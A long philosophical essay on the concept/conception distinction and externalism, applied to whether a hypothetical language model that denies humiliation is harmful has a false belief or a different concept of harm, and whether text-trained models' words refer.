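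She objects that Burge has to treat the patient's mistake as conceptual. If "arthritis affects only the joints" is an ordinary medical claim, the doctors in Burge's other community may have the same concept as ours but a different theory of the disease. They may even know more than our doctors. Perhaps they have discovered that the virus that inflames the joints also inflames the ligaments. The two patients would then share a concept, and Burge's argument would fail.

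Burge appeals to the dictionary, but Wikforss replies that a dictionary definition can change because doctors have changed their theory, while the word keeps its meaning. Here she follows the philosopher W. V. Quine, who doubted that one can separate truths of meaning from truths of fact.

On her view, an isolated mistake does not change a person's concept, but a radical misuse of the word does. The person who says they drink "orangutan" for breakfast does not understand the concept of an orangutan at all. Their word expresses something like the concept of an orange fruit drink.

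Sawyer replies that Wikforss confuses the position of the people in Burge's story with that of the philosopher telling it. The patient's neighbours cannot be sure that he is wrong about arthritis, since their own theory may be false. But Burge can stipulate that the word applies only to joint ailments in one community and more widely in the other. Sawyer adds that the objection does not affect the sofa argument, because the sofa theorist knows the definition and his counterpart lives among different objects.

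Wikforss had already argued that Burge cannot rely on stipulation, because he supports his conclusion with intuitions about real English. Still, some English words seem to work the way Burge needs. Someone who thinks a fortnight lasts ten days is wrong about the word's meaning, and no discovery could prove them right. Wikforss has also claimed that social externalism in general depends on people having an incomplete grasp of their own concepts, but Sorgiovanni denies this in *Wittgensteinian content-externalism*.

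Even if Sawyer is right about Burge's story, nobody can settle a real disagreement about harm by stipulation. Developers who disagree with the humiliation model are like the patient's neighbours. They may have excellent reasons to think the model is wrong, but they have to argue for their view of harm as anyone else would.

### Peter and the vixens

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that no particular belief is essential to understanding a word or having a concept. Wikforss (2010), in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, discusses his example of Peter, a competent speaker with unusual views about logic. Peter thinks that "Every *F* is a *G*" can only be true if there is at least one *F*. On his reading, it means

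there is at least one *F*, and nothing is an *F* without being a *G*

Modern logicians normally leave out the requirement that there be an *F*. Peter has also come to believe, from things he read on the internet, that there are no vixens. He therefore denies that every vixen is a vixen.

Few truths seem more obvious than this one, but Peter does not seem to misunderstand any of the words. Many logicians since Aristotle have shared his view of "every", and his belief about vixens is just silly. Burge might say Peter understands "every" incompletely, but Williamson insists that Peter understands it perfectly well and has a mistaken theory.

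If Williamson is right, the example refutes any theory on which everyone who understands "Every vixen is a vixen" must accept it. Wikforss concedes this, although she thinks understanding and belief are connected. She also points out that a belief could be necessary for understanding and still be false. For example, competent users of "tall" may have to accept that if someone is tall, so is anyone a millimetre shorter. If you apply that principle enough times, you can prove that everyone is tall.

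Peacocke's possession conditions are harder to refute, because they require only that you find an inference compelling, not that you accept it all things considered. Two lines in a visual illusion can look unequal even after you have measured them and found them equal. Similarly, "Every vixen is a vixen" might seem true to Peter even though his theory implies otherwise. But Williamson says that Peter has no disposition to accept the sentence, and Wikforss thinks it would be ad hoc to insist that he has a hidden one.

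Peacocke could look for inferences that no competent person doubts. But the logician Vann McGee, who clearly understands the word "if", has criticized even *modus ponens*, the step from "if *A* then *B*" and *A* to *B*. It is harder to imagine a competent person who doubts that "*A* and *B*" implies *A*, so Peacocke's condition for conjunction may survive. There is much more room for theoretical disagreement about harm than about conjunction.

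Peter's case does not refute a looser condition that requires enough of the usual beliefs but no particular one. Williamson himself says that Peter's orthodox use of words elsewhere makes up for his unorthodox view of this sentence. Rattan and Wikforss similarly distinguish three kinds of view that connect understanding with knowledge or justification in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, and argue that Williamson refutes only the most demanding kind.

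Williamson wants to drop the requirement of belief. He thinks people fail to understand a word when they have too little causal contact with the practice of using it. Wikforss objects that two people can share a concept without any contact between them. Contact is not sufficient either unless it includes successful communication, which requires that people already understand each other. Her own condition is vague, since she does not say how many of the usual beliefs are enough.

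### Having a concept as answering to a standard

Greenberg thinks the whole debate rests on a mistaken picture of what it is to have a thought. Most theories hold that having a concept is being disposed to use it correctly, and differ about what correct use involves. On such theories, any systematic error may mean that the thinker has a different concept. When this result is too implausible, as with Burge's patient, philosophers usually say that deference makes up for the error.

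Greenberg argues that being willing to defer to someone with an ability does not give you that ability. Suppose you can recognise jazz and I can't, but I would change my use of the word if you corrected me. I still can't recognise jazz when you are absent or don't correct me. Peacocke avoids this problem by treating deference as a second way to have thoughts with a concept, but he doesn't explain what the two ways have in common. If he can add one exception to his theory, it is unclear why he should not add others.

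Some people also seem to think with concepts they have not mastered when they have nobody to defer to. Newton could not defer to anyone about limits, because nobody understood them better than he did. Before most judges had encountered economic theory, a judge might have reasoned that a precaution was worth taking when its expected benefit exceeded its cost. It would be natural to say that the judge was using the concept of expected utility without having mastered it or knowing that anyone else used it.

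Greenberg proposes instead that having a concept means, at least in part, being responsible to its standards. You can be subject to a standard you are not disposed to meet, as people often are in morality. Errors then count against your understanding without showing that you were thinking of something else. But there are limits. Someone who breaks the rules of chess is still subject to them, while someone who moves the pieces at random may not be playing chess.

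Greenberg offers this view tentatively and does not fully explain what makes a thinker subject to a standard. Possible answers include belonging to a community, taking part in an activity, and having a certain evolutionary history. Other people applying the standard is not enough, since we expect thermometers to be accurate but don't credit them with the concept of temperature. Developers who hold a language model to the ordinary standard for harm would need a further reason to think that the model itself is responsible to it.

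### One error, several errors and pervasive error

None of these views was designed for language models, but they have different implications for the humiliation model. Suppose there are three versions of that model. The first is wrong only about humiliation. The second also denies that fraud, slander or loneliness can harm anyone, because it counts only bodily damage as harm. The third applies the word "harm" almost at random, for instance to a good night's sleep but not to a broken leg. The table assumes that models can have concepts of some kind.

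| View | Wrong only about humiliation | Counts only bodily damage | Wrong about almost everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacocke | Has the concept, unless the error violates its possession condition | May lack full mastery, but can have beliefs about harm if it defers | Has no beliefs about harm unless it at least knows what kind of thing harm is, and defers |
| Segal | May have a slightly different concept, but we can usually ignore the difference | Probably has its own, narrower concept | Has some other concept, or is impossible to interpret |
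| McKinsey | Has the concept if it is wrong only about the effects of humiliation | Lacks the concept, but can refer to whatever its users call "harm" | Can at most refer to whatever its users call "harm" |
| Wikforss | Has the concept and a false belief | Has the concept if its other judgements are mostly true | Does not have the concept |
| Williamson | Can understand "harm" fully | Can understand "harm" fully if it uses the word fluently enough with others | Does not understand "harm" |
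| Greenberg | Has the concept if it is responsible to the ordinary standard | Has the concept if it is responsible to the ordinary standard | Probably lacks the concept, like the random chess player |

The model that counts only bodily damage as harm is the hardest to classify, partly because it is unclear how many errors it makes. It has one false belief about what harm is, but that belief could lead to thousands of wrong answers about fraud, slander and loneliness. But if most of its conversations were about injuries, most of its judgements about harm would still be true.

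## The view that no line separates concept from belief

We could more easily classify the model that counts only bodily damage as harm if we knew which beliefs belong to the concept of harm and which are merely about harm. Peacocke assumes such a division in his account of possession conditions. Quine argued that nobody had managed to draw it, and some later philosophers concluded that a thinker's concepts depend on everything the thinker believes.

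### Quine's attack on analyticity

Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it is true because of what its words mean, and synthetic if its truth also depends on what the world is like. "No bachelor is married" seems to be analytic, while "No bachelor on this street owns a dog" is clearly synthetic. Any analytic truths about harm would be the obvious candidates for the beliefs that make up the concept. Someone who denied one would mean something else by "harm", while someone who denied a synthetic truth about harm would just have a false belief.

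Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that attempts to explain analyticity are circular. He had no objection to "No unmarried man is married", which stays true however we reinterpret "man" and "married". We can turn "No bachelor is married" into that sentence by replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man", but only because the two expressions are synonyms, so we need to know what makes them synonyms.

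A dictionary can't make two expressions synonyms, because lexicographers only report how people already use words. Two expressions can differ in meaning even if swapping them in ordinary factual sentences never turns a truth into a falsehood. If all creatures with hearts have kidneys, and the other way round, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are such a pair. Swapping them can turn a truth into a falsehood in sentences about what is necessarily true, but Quine thinks that we understand this use of "necessarily" only if we already understand "analytic". He finds synonymy perfectly clear only when somebody has explicitly introduced one expression as an abbreviation of another.

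Quine also thinks we test beliefs in groups. If a thermometer reads 90°C in a pan of boiling water, you might doubt that water boils at 100°C, but you might also doubt the thermometer or remember that you are up a mountain. Quine concludes that we can keep any belief if we change enough of the others, and that no belief is immune to revision. People had proposed giving up a law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics. We would give up the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street much more readily, but Quine considers this a difference of degree.

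Most people would similarly give up "Insults harm people" sooner than "Harm leaves someone worse off", but they might come to doubt even the second. A traveller who breaks a leg on the way to the airport, and so misses a plane that crashes, seems to have been harmed, yet she is better off than she would have been otherwise. If Quine is right, someone who gives up the second belief has changed their mind more drastically than someone who gives up the first, but there is no separate fact about whether they now mean something different by "harm".

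The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) reports that philosophers have become more optimistic about finding a workable version of the analytic/synthetic distinction, though it remains controversial. *Verbal Disputes*, for example, tentatively reconstructs one from the way disputes proceed. But even with a general defence of analyticity, we would not know which beliefs about harm are analytic.

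### If every belief counts

Quine's argument leads to holism only if we also assume that some of the inferences people make with a word help determine its meaning. If some do, and no principle separates these from the rest, then all of them do. The inferences also connect each word to every other. "Squirrel" is connected to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", so a new belief about Australia could slightly change what someone means by "squirrel".

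On a strict version of this view, two people share a concept only if they share all their beliefs, so a person who learns that Seattle's zoo has four elephants acquires a new concept of an elephant. Someone who used to think that dogs make good pets, and now denies it, has not rejected the claim they once accepted, because the old belief and the new one contain different concepts. If each of a person's beliefs helps to determine what they are thinking about, it is also hard to see how they could be wrong.

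If no line separates concept from belief, a false belief and a different concept would no longer be alternative diagnoses of the humiliation model. Any difference in belief would also be a difference in concept, so the claim the model denied would not be the one its users accepted. Developers could not correct the model's belief about humiliation without also changing its concept of harm.

Holists can avoid these results by allowing different sets of beliefs to produce the same meaning, much as students can get the same grade with different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the strict version needs the extra assumption that every difference in what determines meaning changes the meaning. A holist who drops this assumption has to explain which differences matter, which is close to the question Quine thought had no answer.

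### Machery's case for dropping the notion

Machery (2009), in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, also thinks that people's concepts differ, but he uses "concept" as he believes psychologists do. In this sense, someone's concept of dogs is the information about dogs that they retrieve from long-term memory by default, whatever the task. Burge or Millikan would call this information part of a conception.

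Machery argues that this information comes in at least three kinds, which psychologists call prototypes (what dogs are typically like), exemplars (memories of particular dogs) and theories (knowledge of causes and functions, which might explain why dogs bark). He thinks most people have all three for dogs and often use them in separate mental processes.

Some of Machery's evidence comes from a study in which he and Selja Seppälä gave people pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, whales are fish" and "In a sense, whales are not fish". Between 20% and 80% of participants, depending on the pair, accepted both sentences. Machery suggests that they used a prototype to answer one and a theory to answer the other. If they treat neither answer as a correction of the other, he counts the prototype and the theory as two concepts. By the same criterion, a model could have two concepts of harm if it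 recited a good definition but judged cases by their resemblance to typical injuries. The whale result is weak evidence, though, because the phrase "in a sense" invites people to look for a sense in which each sentence is true. Machery suspects that people would accept both without the phrase, but acknowledges that there is no clear evidence of this.

He concludes that psychologists should probably stop using the word "concept". Scientific terms are most useful when they pick out natural kinds, whose members have many important properties in common for some underlying reason. Samples of water, for example, share many properties because they consist of the same molecules. Prototypes, exemplars and theories have little in common, so psychologists who look for general laws about concepts may be wasting their time.

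This conclusion may be too drastic. In *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, Weiskopf (2010) thinks the evidence supports recognising several kinds of concept, and that this is no reason to abolish the category. Richard Samuels and Michael Ferreira, also replying to Machery, point out that metal can be a natural kind even though gold and lead are different kinds of metal.

Even if psychologists took Machery's advice, the philosopher's notion of a concept could survive. Machery doesn't claim that anyone needs a particular prototype of a dog to have beliefs about dogs.

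### Bosworth's doubts about political concepts

Political philosophers often say that socialists and libertarians share the concept of justice but have rival conceptions of it. This is supposed to explain how people who disagree so much can be arguing about the same thing. The political theorist Will Bosworth, in *What Even is the Concept / Conception Distinction in Political Philosophy?*, says that neither he nor his readers understand the distinction. He considers several versions of it, from W. B. Gallie's essentially contested concepts to Sally Haslanger's social kinds, and argues that every attempt to find a concept that unites the conceptions backfires. As a result, he thinks, philosophers pay too much attention to merely verbal disputes.

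Suppose one person says poverty makes people less free because they can't afford to travel, and another says it doesn't because nobody is stopping them. They may agree about what poor people can afford and what the law allows. If they keep arguing about what freedom really is, they may be arguing over something they could settle by choosing clearer words. *Ambiguity and vagueness in political terminology* (Dowding and Bosworth, 2018) recommends "coding decisions" for dealing with imprecise political language. Here, the two people could use one term for having the means to travel and another for not being stopped.

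They might still disagree about which of the two a government should protect, and that dispute would not be merely verbal. In *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, Brun offers a way to preserve what is attractive about the distinction. Two theorists can develop rival accounts without talking past each other if they can make clear in practice that they share a starting point. Our two speakers might agree, for instance, that prisoners are unfree and that this is bad for them. Brun's proposal suggests that people can have a real disagreement without first identifying a concept that all their conceptions share, though they do need to agree on something.

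### Rey's argument from stability

Rey (2009), reviewing Machery's book in *Doing Without Concepts*, argues that psychologists already rely on shared concepts. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. A psychologist who says that people see one line as longer assumes that they share the concept of being longer. Similarly, gamblers who expect black after a run of reds all commit the same fallacy only if they share the concept of being more likely.

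The same illusion about length can affect two people, yet it is hard to find anything in their stored knowledge that could be their shared concept of length. One person's understanding of length may include special relativity while the other's does not, and one may think of fingers where the other thinks of string. Rey also asks why we should call people's different bodies of information concepts of dogs unless they are all about the same thing.

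Arguments need a common subject too. Many people's prototype of a doctor may be a man in a white coat. If they found the idea of a young woman doctor in a dark coat as unintelligible as a round square, we would have reason to think they lacked the concept of a doctor. Because they can understand the idea, it is worth giving them evidence that their picture is too narrow. As Rey puts it in *Concepts versus conceptions (again)* (2010), "Concepts are what remain stable across variability in conceptions".

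Rey therefore accepts much of Machery's evidence but thinks it concerns conceptions. People use whatever information works, which varies between people and tasks, and there may be no general theory of all this information. Rey remarks that there is probably no general theory of the ways to skin a cat either, but we still need the concept of a cat.

Machery replies that his account has the virtue of giving people different concepts, which explains why they classify things differently. But different conceptions would explain that just as well. Rey's examples are about what people have in common, and to these Machery answers that psychology does not need an account of when two people have the same concept. That may be true of research on how one person sorts objects, but it is less plausible for a claim that many people suffer from the same illusion.

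These arguments show at most that something has to stay the same while conceptions vary. Rey prefers an externalist explanation, in which a concept depends on some relation to the outside world, and prototypes and theories are means of using the concept. Quine's attack does not threaten externalism directly, because externalism requires no list of essential beliefs. But Rey admits that no externalist theory is yet satisfactory. One difficulty is explaining what makes a use of a concept mistaken. If foxes at dusk regularly make someone think "dog", a causal theory has to explain why the concept of a dog does not cover foxes at dusk.

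### Whether similar conceptions are enough

Holists can reply to Rey that people's concepts only have to be similar. Block lists this in *Holism* (1998) as one of three standard replies. The others are to divide meaning into two parts, and to accept that there is no real difference between changing meanings and changing beliefs.

Rey objects that serious psychological explanations require identical concepts. This seems too strict. Segal points out that astronomers can sometimes treat the planets as spheres, and psychologists could likewise generalise about everyone whose concept of length is roughly the same. Disagreement is more of a problem for the view that similar concepts are enough. If you say that the cat is ill, and a neighbour with a slightly different concept of a cat says that it isn't, it is unclear what it would mean for the two statements to contradict each other approximately.

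Two people may also share few beliefs about a thing. Someone who has never been to Omaha may know only that it is a city, while a resident knows its streets, schools and weather. Some holists reply that only the beliefs relevant to a conversation count. When a host offers a guest sugar with coffee, they need only share the belief that sugar is sweet. But when people disagree, the belief they don't share is usually relevant.

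The most serious difficulty is how to measure similarity. You and your neighbour may both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. But for a strict holist, you share these beliefs only if you share the concepts of a mammal and a pet, and those depend on all your other beliefs. We would therefore need to know which concepts were identical before we could count the similarities. Eric Lormand proposed giving each word several meanings so that people could share some of them, but Margolis and Laurence reply that these meanings would be unstable for much the same reason.

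One solution is to compare beliefs by what would make them true. Your belief and your neighbour's are both true if cats are mammals, so they match even if the two of you associate different information with the words. Block's two-part theories can help in this way, but only if "cat" and "mammal" have the same extensions for both of you, so similarity can supplement a shared extension but cannot replace it.

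### Measuring overlap in models

Holism may seem particularly natural for language models. On distributional theories, a word's meaning depends on the patterns in which it occurs with other words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes these theories among the routes to holism. Further training on almost any subject could then slightly change what a model means by "harm". There would be little point in asking whether the model had exactly the same concept as its users, but researchers could still measure how far their conceptions overlapped. One simple measure is

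overlap = (cases on which the model and its users agree) / (all cases tested)

This approach uses verdicts about particular cases, so researchers don't have to match the model's beliefs with the users' one by one. They still have to assume that the model and the users understand the case descriptions the same way.

A measure like this would let researchers score humiliation, fraud and slander separately and track each score across versions of a model. They could also compare how much the model differs from people with how much people differ from each other. Machery reports, from work by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, that different people's ratings of how typical things are of a category correlate at only about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The same person's ratings on two occasions correlate at about 0.8. Harm would need its own figures, but if a model's ratings matched a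 typical user's as closely as another user's did, it would be unreasonable to demand much closer agreement.

The score would depend heavily on the choice of cases. Suppose a test contains 1,000 scenes, 50 of them humiliations, and a model is wrong about all the humiliations and nothing else. It would score 95%. A model that made 50 unrelated mistakes would get the same score, although the first model might need only one correction. If half the scenes were humiliations, the first model's score would fall to 50% even though the model had not changed. Researchers could give the more important cases extra weight, but they would have to decide which judgements matter most to the concept of harm.

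Overlap is also the same whichever side is mistaken. If most users once thought humiliation was harmless and a model classed it as harmful, the model's score would fall even though it was right. To call either side mistaken, we have to assume both are answering the same question. Developers could not tell from a low score for humiliation whether the model needed evidence about its effects or a second word for bodily injury.

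Small differences can also add up. If each update to a model changes its verdict on a different 5% of cases, each version will agree with the previous one on 95% of cases, but after twenty updates the model will disagree with the original on every case. We could not tell from the scores whether the model's beliefs about harm had gradually changed or whether it had begun to use the word "harm" for something else.

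## Whether a model trained on text can have human concepts

A model can have a mistaken belief about harm only if it can think about harm. Many people doubt that a system trained on text can think about anything outside the text. The best-known version of this doubt comes from a story by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words as they do. It can say all the right things about coconuts but couldn't pick one out, because it has only encountered the word. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus does not know what "coconut" means, and that language models don't know what their words mean either. *Meaning without reference in large language models* retells the story and rejects this conclusion.

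### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) answer this doubt with externalism in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. Suppose some ants crawling through sand trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" by chance. The ants have not said anything. Now suppose Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence after reading it in a very short article. Luke has said something about Peano, though it is false, because Gödel proved the theorem. Luke knows nothing else about Peano and could not tell him from Gödel, but he can still refer to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

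A model trained on the same article might be like Luke. People wrote the words in its training data to talk about things, whereas the shapes in the ants' trail were accidental. Mandelkern and Linzen take the central question to be whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They leave this open, but think the model's ability to converse in ordinary ways counts in its favour. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would presumably accept that he had joined our community and could refer to things he had never seen.

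But Izzy is human, so we assume he has a mind. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. If the humiliation model's word "harm" refers to harm, its sentence "Humiliation never harms anyone" is false. But a sentence can be false without expressing anyone's false belief. A misprint in a textbook can turn a true sentence about harm into a false one, even though the textbook has no concept of harm.

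### Perception as missing knowledge

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that some machines could share our concepts as well as our words. He imagines a medical chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. The chatbot has never had a headache, but Burge's arthritis patient can think about arthritis despite lacking knowledge that other people have. Butlin treats the chatbot's lack of perception as another form of incomplete understanding. This form is unusual because the chatbot may know everything in the textbooks about headaches without ever having felt any pain.

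Butlin thinks that language can give a system our concepts only if the system has internal states whose function is to carry information about things such as skin and rashes, and can recombine those states. For example, if it can think that the skin is red and the plant is green, it must also be able to think that the skin is green and the plant is red. Other people's usage can then help determine what its concepts apply to. If a chatbot calls a marker-pen drawing on someone's arm a "tattoo", and changes how it uses the word when the user corrects it, its readiness to accept the correction is a reason to think that it has the same concept of a tattoo as we do.

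He thinks a chatbot could have concepts of this kind, but he does not attribute them to bare language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The medical chatbot does its job well only if it is right about the patient, so its internal states have the function of tracking the patient's condition. GPT-3 only had to continue texts in a likely way. It may correctly answer that Richard I was king before John because such sentences are common, without representing either king.

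Today's assistants may be on the chatbot side of this distinction. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that post-training can give a model's internal states the function Butlin requires, because this training favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks Butlin's distinction between language models and chatbots is absurd. Suppose developers give a language model the training that makes a chatbot, but the model is already so good at dialogue that the training changes nothing in it. On Butlin's view, the new chatbot could understand language while an identical copy of the original model could not. Externalists may not find this so strange, since they already accept that thinkers who are the same inside can have different concepts.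 But it is stranger that one of the copies would have no concepts of the world at all.

A model's lack of perception might matter more for harm than for tattoos, because many harms are painful. Some philosophers think that only someone who has felt pain can have the concept of pain. Butlin doubts this. He adds that even if they are right, people who have never felt or seen something can have another concept of it that is good enough to understand the word. Like Millikan, he mentions Helen Keller. A model might similarly understand that burns are painful, and it could recognise fraud as harmful without thinking about pain.

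### Training in place of intentions

Saul Kripke, who developed the account of names that Luke's case illustrates, thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you lack that intention, so you are not using the name to refer to the emperor.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, and so no intentions, but argues that the names they produce still refer. People mostly use names automatically. Koch thinks that once they have learned a name, it keeps referring to the same person unless they decide to use it differently. When a person first learns a name, something must connect their use of it to earlier use, usually an intention. In a language model, training makes this connection, because developers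 design the model to pick up words and use them just as they are used in the texts.

This argument is more convincing for pre-training than for later training. Koch accepts that someone could train a system to depart from human usage. Suppose developers reward a model for calling a request "harmful" whenever it breaks any company rule, including a rule against swearing. That training would pull the word away from its ordinary use, and "harmful" might become a little like the aardvark's name.

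Koch's argument also doesn't show that the humiliation model has a false belief about harm. That would require a separate argument that the model has beliefs, because a model with no mental states could produce a false statement without having a belief to correct.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) want to free externalism from assumptions that apply only to humans. They imagine a neural network called SmartCredit that gives a woman called Lucie a score of 550, and her bank therefore refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. She can't learn this from the network's calculations, and with different training data the same network could have learned to guess political affiliation. Its history is more helpful, because programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases and adjusted it until its scores came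 close to those given by human assessors.

Cappelen and Dever, like Koch, take an existing externalist theory and remove whatever merely reflects how humans happen to communicate. One resulting principle is that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training, and it needs no intention to do so. They also apply this approach to the predicate "high risk", which is more like "harmful" than a name is.

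It is hard to know when this method has removed too much. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of what a model has learned about the name, the model will be referring to the boxer even when it tells some other Muhammad his credit score. They also object that most effects do not represent their causes.

### What a word's history leaves open

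In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues that a word's history cannot determine its reference by itself. History can explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to Putnam's XYZ, because there has never been any XYZ on Earth. But it can't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Every sample of water anyone has pointed to contained oxygen, so oxygen is part of the word's history too.

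If we defer to chemists about what counts as "water", we have to defer to the right subset of their uses. Chemists call pure H2O "water" and do not call pure oxygen "water", but they also ask for a glass of water when they want something from the tap, and even in the laboratory, how pure a sample must be depends on the experiment. Ostertag doubts that anyone can explain how we pick out the right uses without mentioning speakers' beliefs or abilities, which the appeal to history was supposed to make unnecessary.

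The same objection applies to "harm." Many events that people call harmful also involve pain, bodily damage, or somebody to blame, so the word's history includes these too. If most of the clear examples were injuries, we could not tell from the word's history alone whether it referred to harm or to bodily injury. Something else must settle this for human speakers, and a model would need to have it too or inherit it from them.

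Ostertag leaves open the possibility that models' words can refer. He sees no barrier in principle if models can have the right intentions, or if reference does not require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### Meaning from connections between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill answer the octopus story differently. They think reference is only one aspect of meaning, and an optional one. "Justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to what it refers to. Even "postage stamp" gets its meaning from its connections with payment, letters and delivery, rather than from typical stamps. We can imagine stamps that are made of glass, larger than a house, or too small to see. They would still be stamps if people paid for them and attached them to letters to have the letters delivered.

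A model can learn many of the connections between concepts from text, because the people who wrote the text were using those concepts. Piantadosi and Hill cite research in which models' representations of words captured scales such as the one from "safe" to "dangerous". A model that connected "harm" with injury, loss, apology and compensation could have much of the human concept of harm without having been hurt.

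Like holism, though, this view makes it harder to separate a false belief from a different concept. Piantadosi and Hill say that when credit cards became a new form of payment, the meaning of "postage stamp" changed slightly too. The humiliation model lacks a connection that most people make between humiliation and harm, so its mistake also makes its concept of harm slightly different from theirs.

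They similarly say that people revised the reference of "water" when they discovered its chemical composition. Mandelkern and Linzen agree with Putnam that the reference stayed the same. Only that view makes it clear that earlier speakers could have been wrong about the same thing we are right about. Piantadosi and Hill think that concepts become richer by degrees, so they would probably say the humiliation model shares most of our concept of harm.

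That answer faces the usual difficulties with measuring similarity. Millière and Buckner mention another problem, how to get from connections between symbols to the conditions under which a sentence is true. Without such conditions, a model that disagreed with us about humiliation could not be wrong about it. They add that Block's original theory required a concept to connect what a system perceives with what it does, and text-only models do not straightforwardly perceive or act.

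### Outputs without meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject both replies to the octopus story. They think a speaker needs intentions, but only implicit ones, which a child could have without being able to describe them. When someone learns the name "Peano" from a web page, she acquires a concept of Peano, and that concept later leads her to use the name. Her deference to the page consists only of this. If she gave the name to an aardvark, a second concept would guide her use of the name for the aardvark. Deference can't replace the right attitudes, because deferring requires them.

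The way models process text makes Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that they have human concepts. A program first divides the text into tokens, many of which are parts of words, and gives each token a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. The same kind of network can learn from brain scans or protein sequences, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see no way for it to detect that its data are language. They add that if English sentences had the same grammar but completely different meanings, a model trained on them would probably end up with the same weights.

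These points are weaker than they seem. Millière and Buckner explain that a token starts with a generic list of numbers, which the network's layers then adjust to fit the context. A model can therefore treat the two meanings of "bat" differently, even though both start with the same numbers. They also warn against assuming that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. Externalists would expect the same weights to be compatible with different meanings, just as the same brain is in Putnam's story.

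Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument against the view that meaning comes from connections. Some electrical circuits switch on only when both of their inputs are on. They have the same structure as the word "and", but they do not mean "and". For a model's "and" to express conjunction, the sentences on either side of it must already mean something. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that a single circuit has very few connections, and that a language's whole network of connections would be much harder to reinterpret.

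### What deference requires

Much of this dispute depends on what deferring to other speakers requires. Kripke thought it required an intention, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree. Butlin asks for a disposition to change one's use of a word when one learns that experts use it differently. Others think a causal history is enough. Millière and Buckner report that Jessica Pepp defends this view by pointing to children and to people who refer to things involuntarily. She thinks reference can pass from one speaker to another through mechanical repetition.

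Suppose users tell the humiliation model that competent English speakers count humiliation as harm, and its answer does not change. If a causal history is enough to fix reference, its word "harm" may still have the ordinary reference. If deference requires a disposition to accept correction, the model does not defer about this word. Burge's sofa theorist also rejects what everyone else says, but he can see and touch sofas. A text-only model has no comparable contact with harm, so without deference it is harder to explain how it could share our concept.

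If the model does change its answer, that may also be weak evidence about whether it defers to the community. Koch notes that most models are not trained on their conversations with users, so a user's correction may have no effect outside that chat. A model that accepted every correction, including mistaken ones, would be following whoever spoke last rather than the community. Someone who thinks deference requires an intention can also say that training has only taught the model to back down politely.

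A causal history may well be enough to give words meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, although the photocopier intends nothing. But a causal history does not seem enough for having a concept. Søgaard observes that a model could train on an entire text and learn only that capital letters often follow full stops. It would have the same causal connection to the world as a much better model, but nobody would say it understood anything.

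The choice between an intention and a disposition may matter less than it seems. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against expecting more of models than of children, who can refer to things without a clear idea of a speech community. If an implicit intention is just a concept that guides what someone says, whether a model has one depends partly on its internal workings, which researchers can investigate.

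### Where the debate stands

Søgaard identifies five standard positions on whether language models understand meaning. The last column shows how each applies to the humiliation model, assuming that humiliation does harm people.

| Position | Defended by | The model's sentence "Humiliation never harms anyone" |
|---|---|---|
| Models have only syntax | Bender and Koller | Is neither true nor false |
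| Models grasp relations between expressions, but their words do not refer | Piantadosi and Hill | Conflicts with the connections most people make, but it is unclear what would make it false |
| Words refer because the model's internal structure resembles the structure of the world | Søgaard, in earlier work | Is false if the structure around "harm" matches harm and not just injury |
| Words refer because of chains of communication | Mandelkern and Linzen; Cappelen and Dever; Koch | Is false if the word has kept its ordinary reference |
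| Only chatbots' words refer | Butlin; Mollo and Millière | Is false if a chatbot produces it, but not if a bare language model does |

Søgaard suspects that people who say models have only syntax really mean that the models' words do not refer to anything. His suspicion does not fit Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that even a model's "and" has a meaning.

His own view combines internal structure with chains of communication. He cites evidence that models of different languages arrange their words in such similar patterns that researchers can extract bilingual dictionaries without any example translations. He thinks this structure is the more natural explanation for colour words, and communication for names. An explanation based on communication alone would miss some differences between models. Two models trained on the same texts might both learn to complete "Benny slams the" with "door",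 one because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". The first understands the sentence better. Similarly, one model might connect "harm" with people being worse off, and another only with violent language.

Millière and Buckner leave the question open. They think the answer depends on one's theory of meaning and, in many cases, on evidence about trained models. They also describe a puzzle for anyone who thinks models simply inherit reference from human texts. Models can apparently invent names that nobody has used before, such as names for the parts of a picture they have just drawn with typed characters. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who raised the puzzle, suggest that we should credit models with intentions if doing so best explains their behaviour. If they are right, models may meet Kripke's requirement after all.

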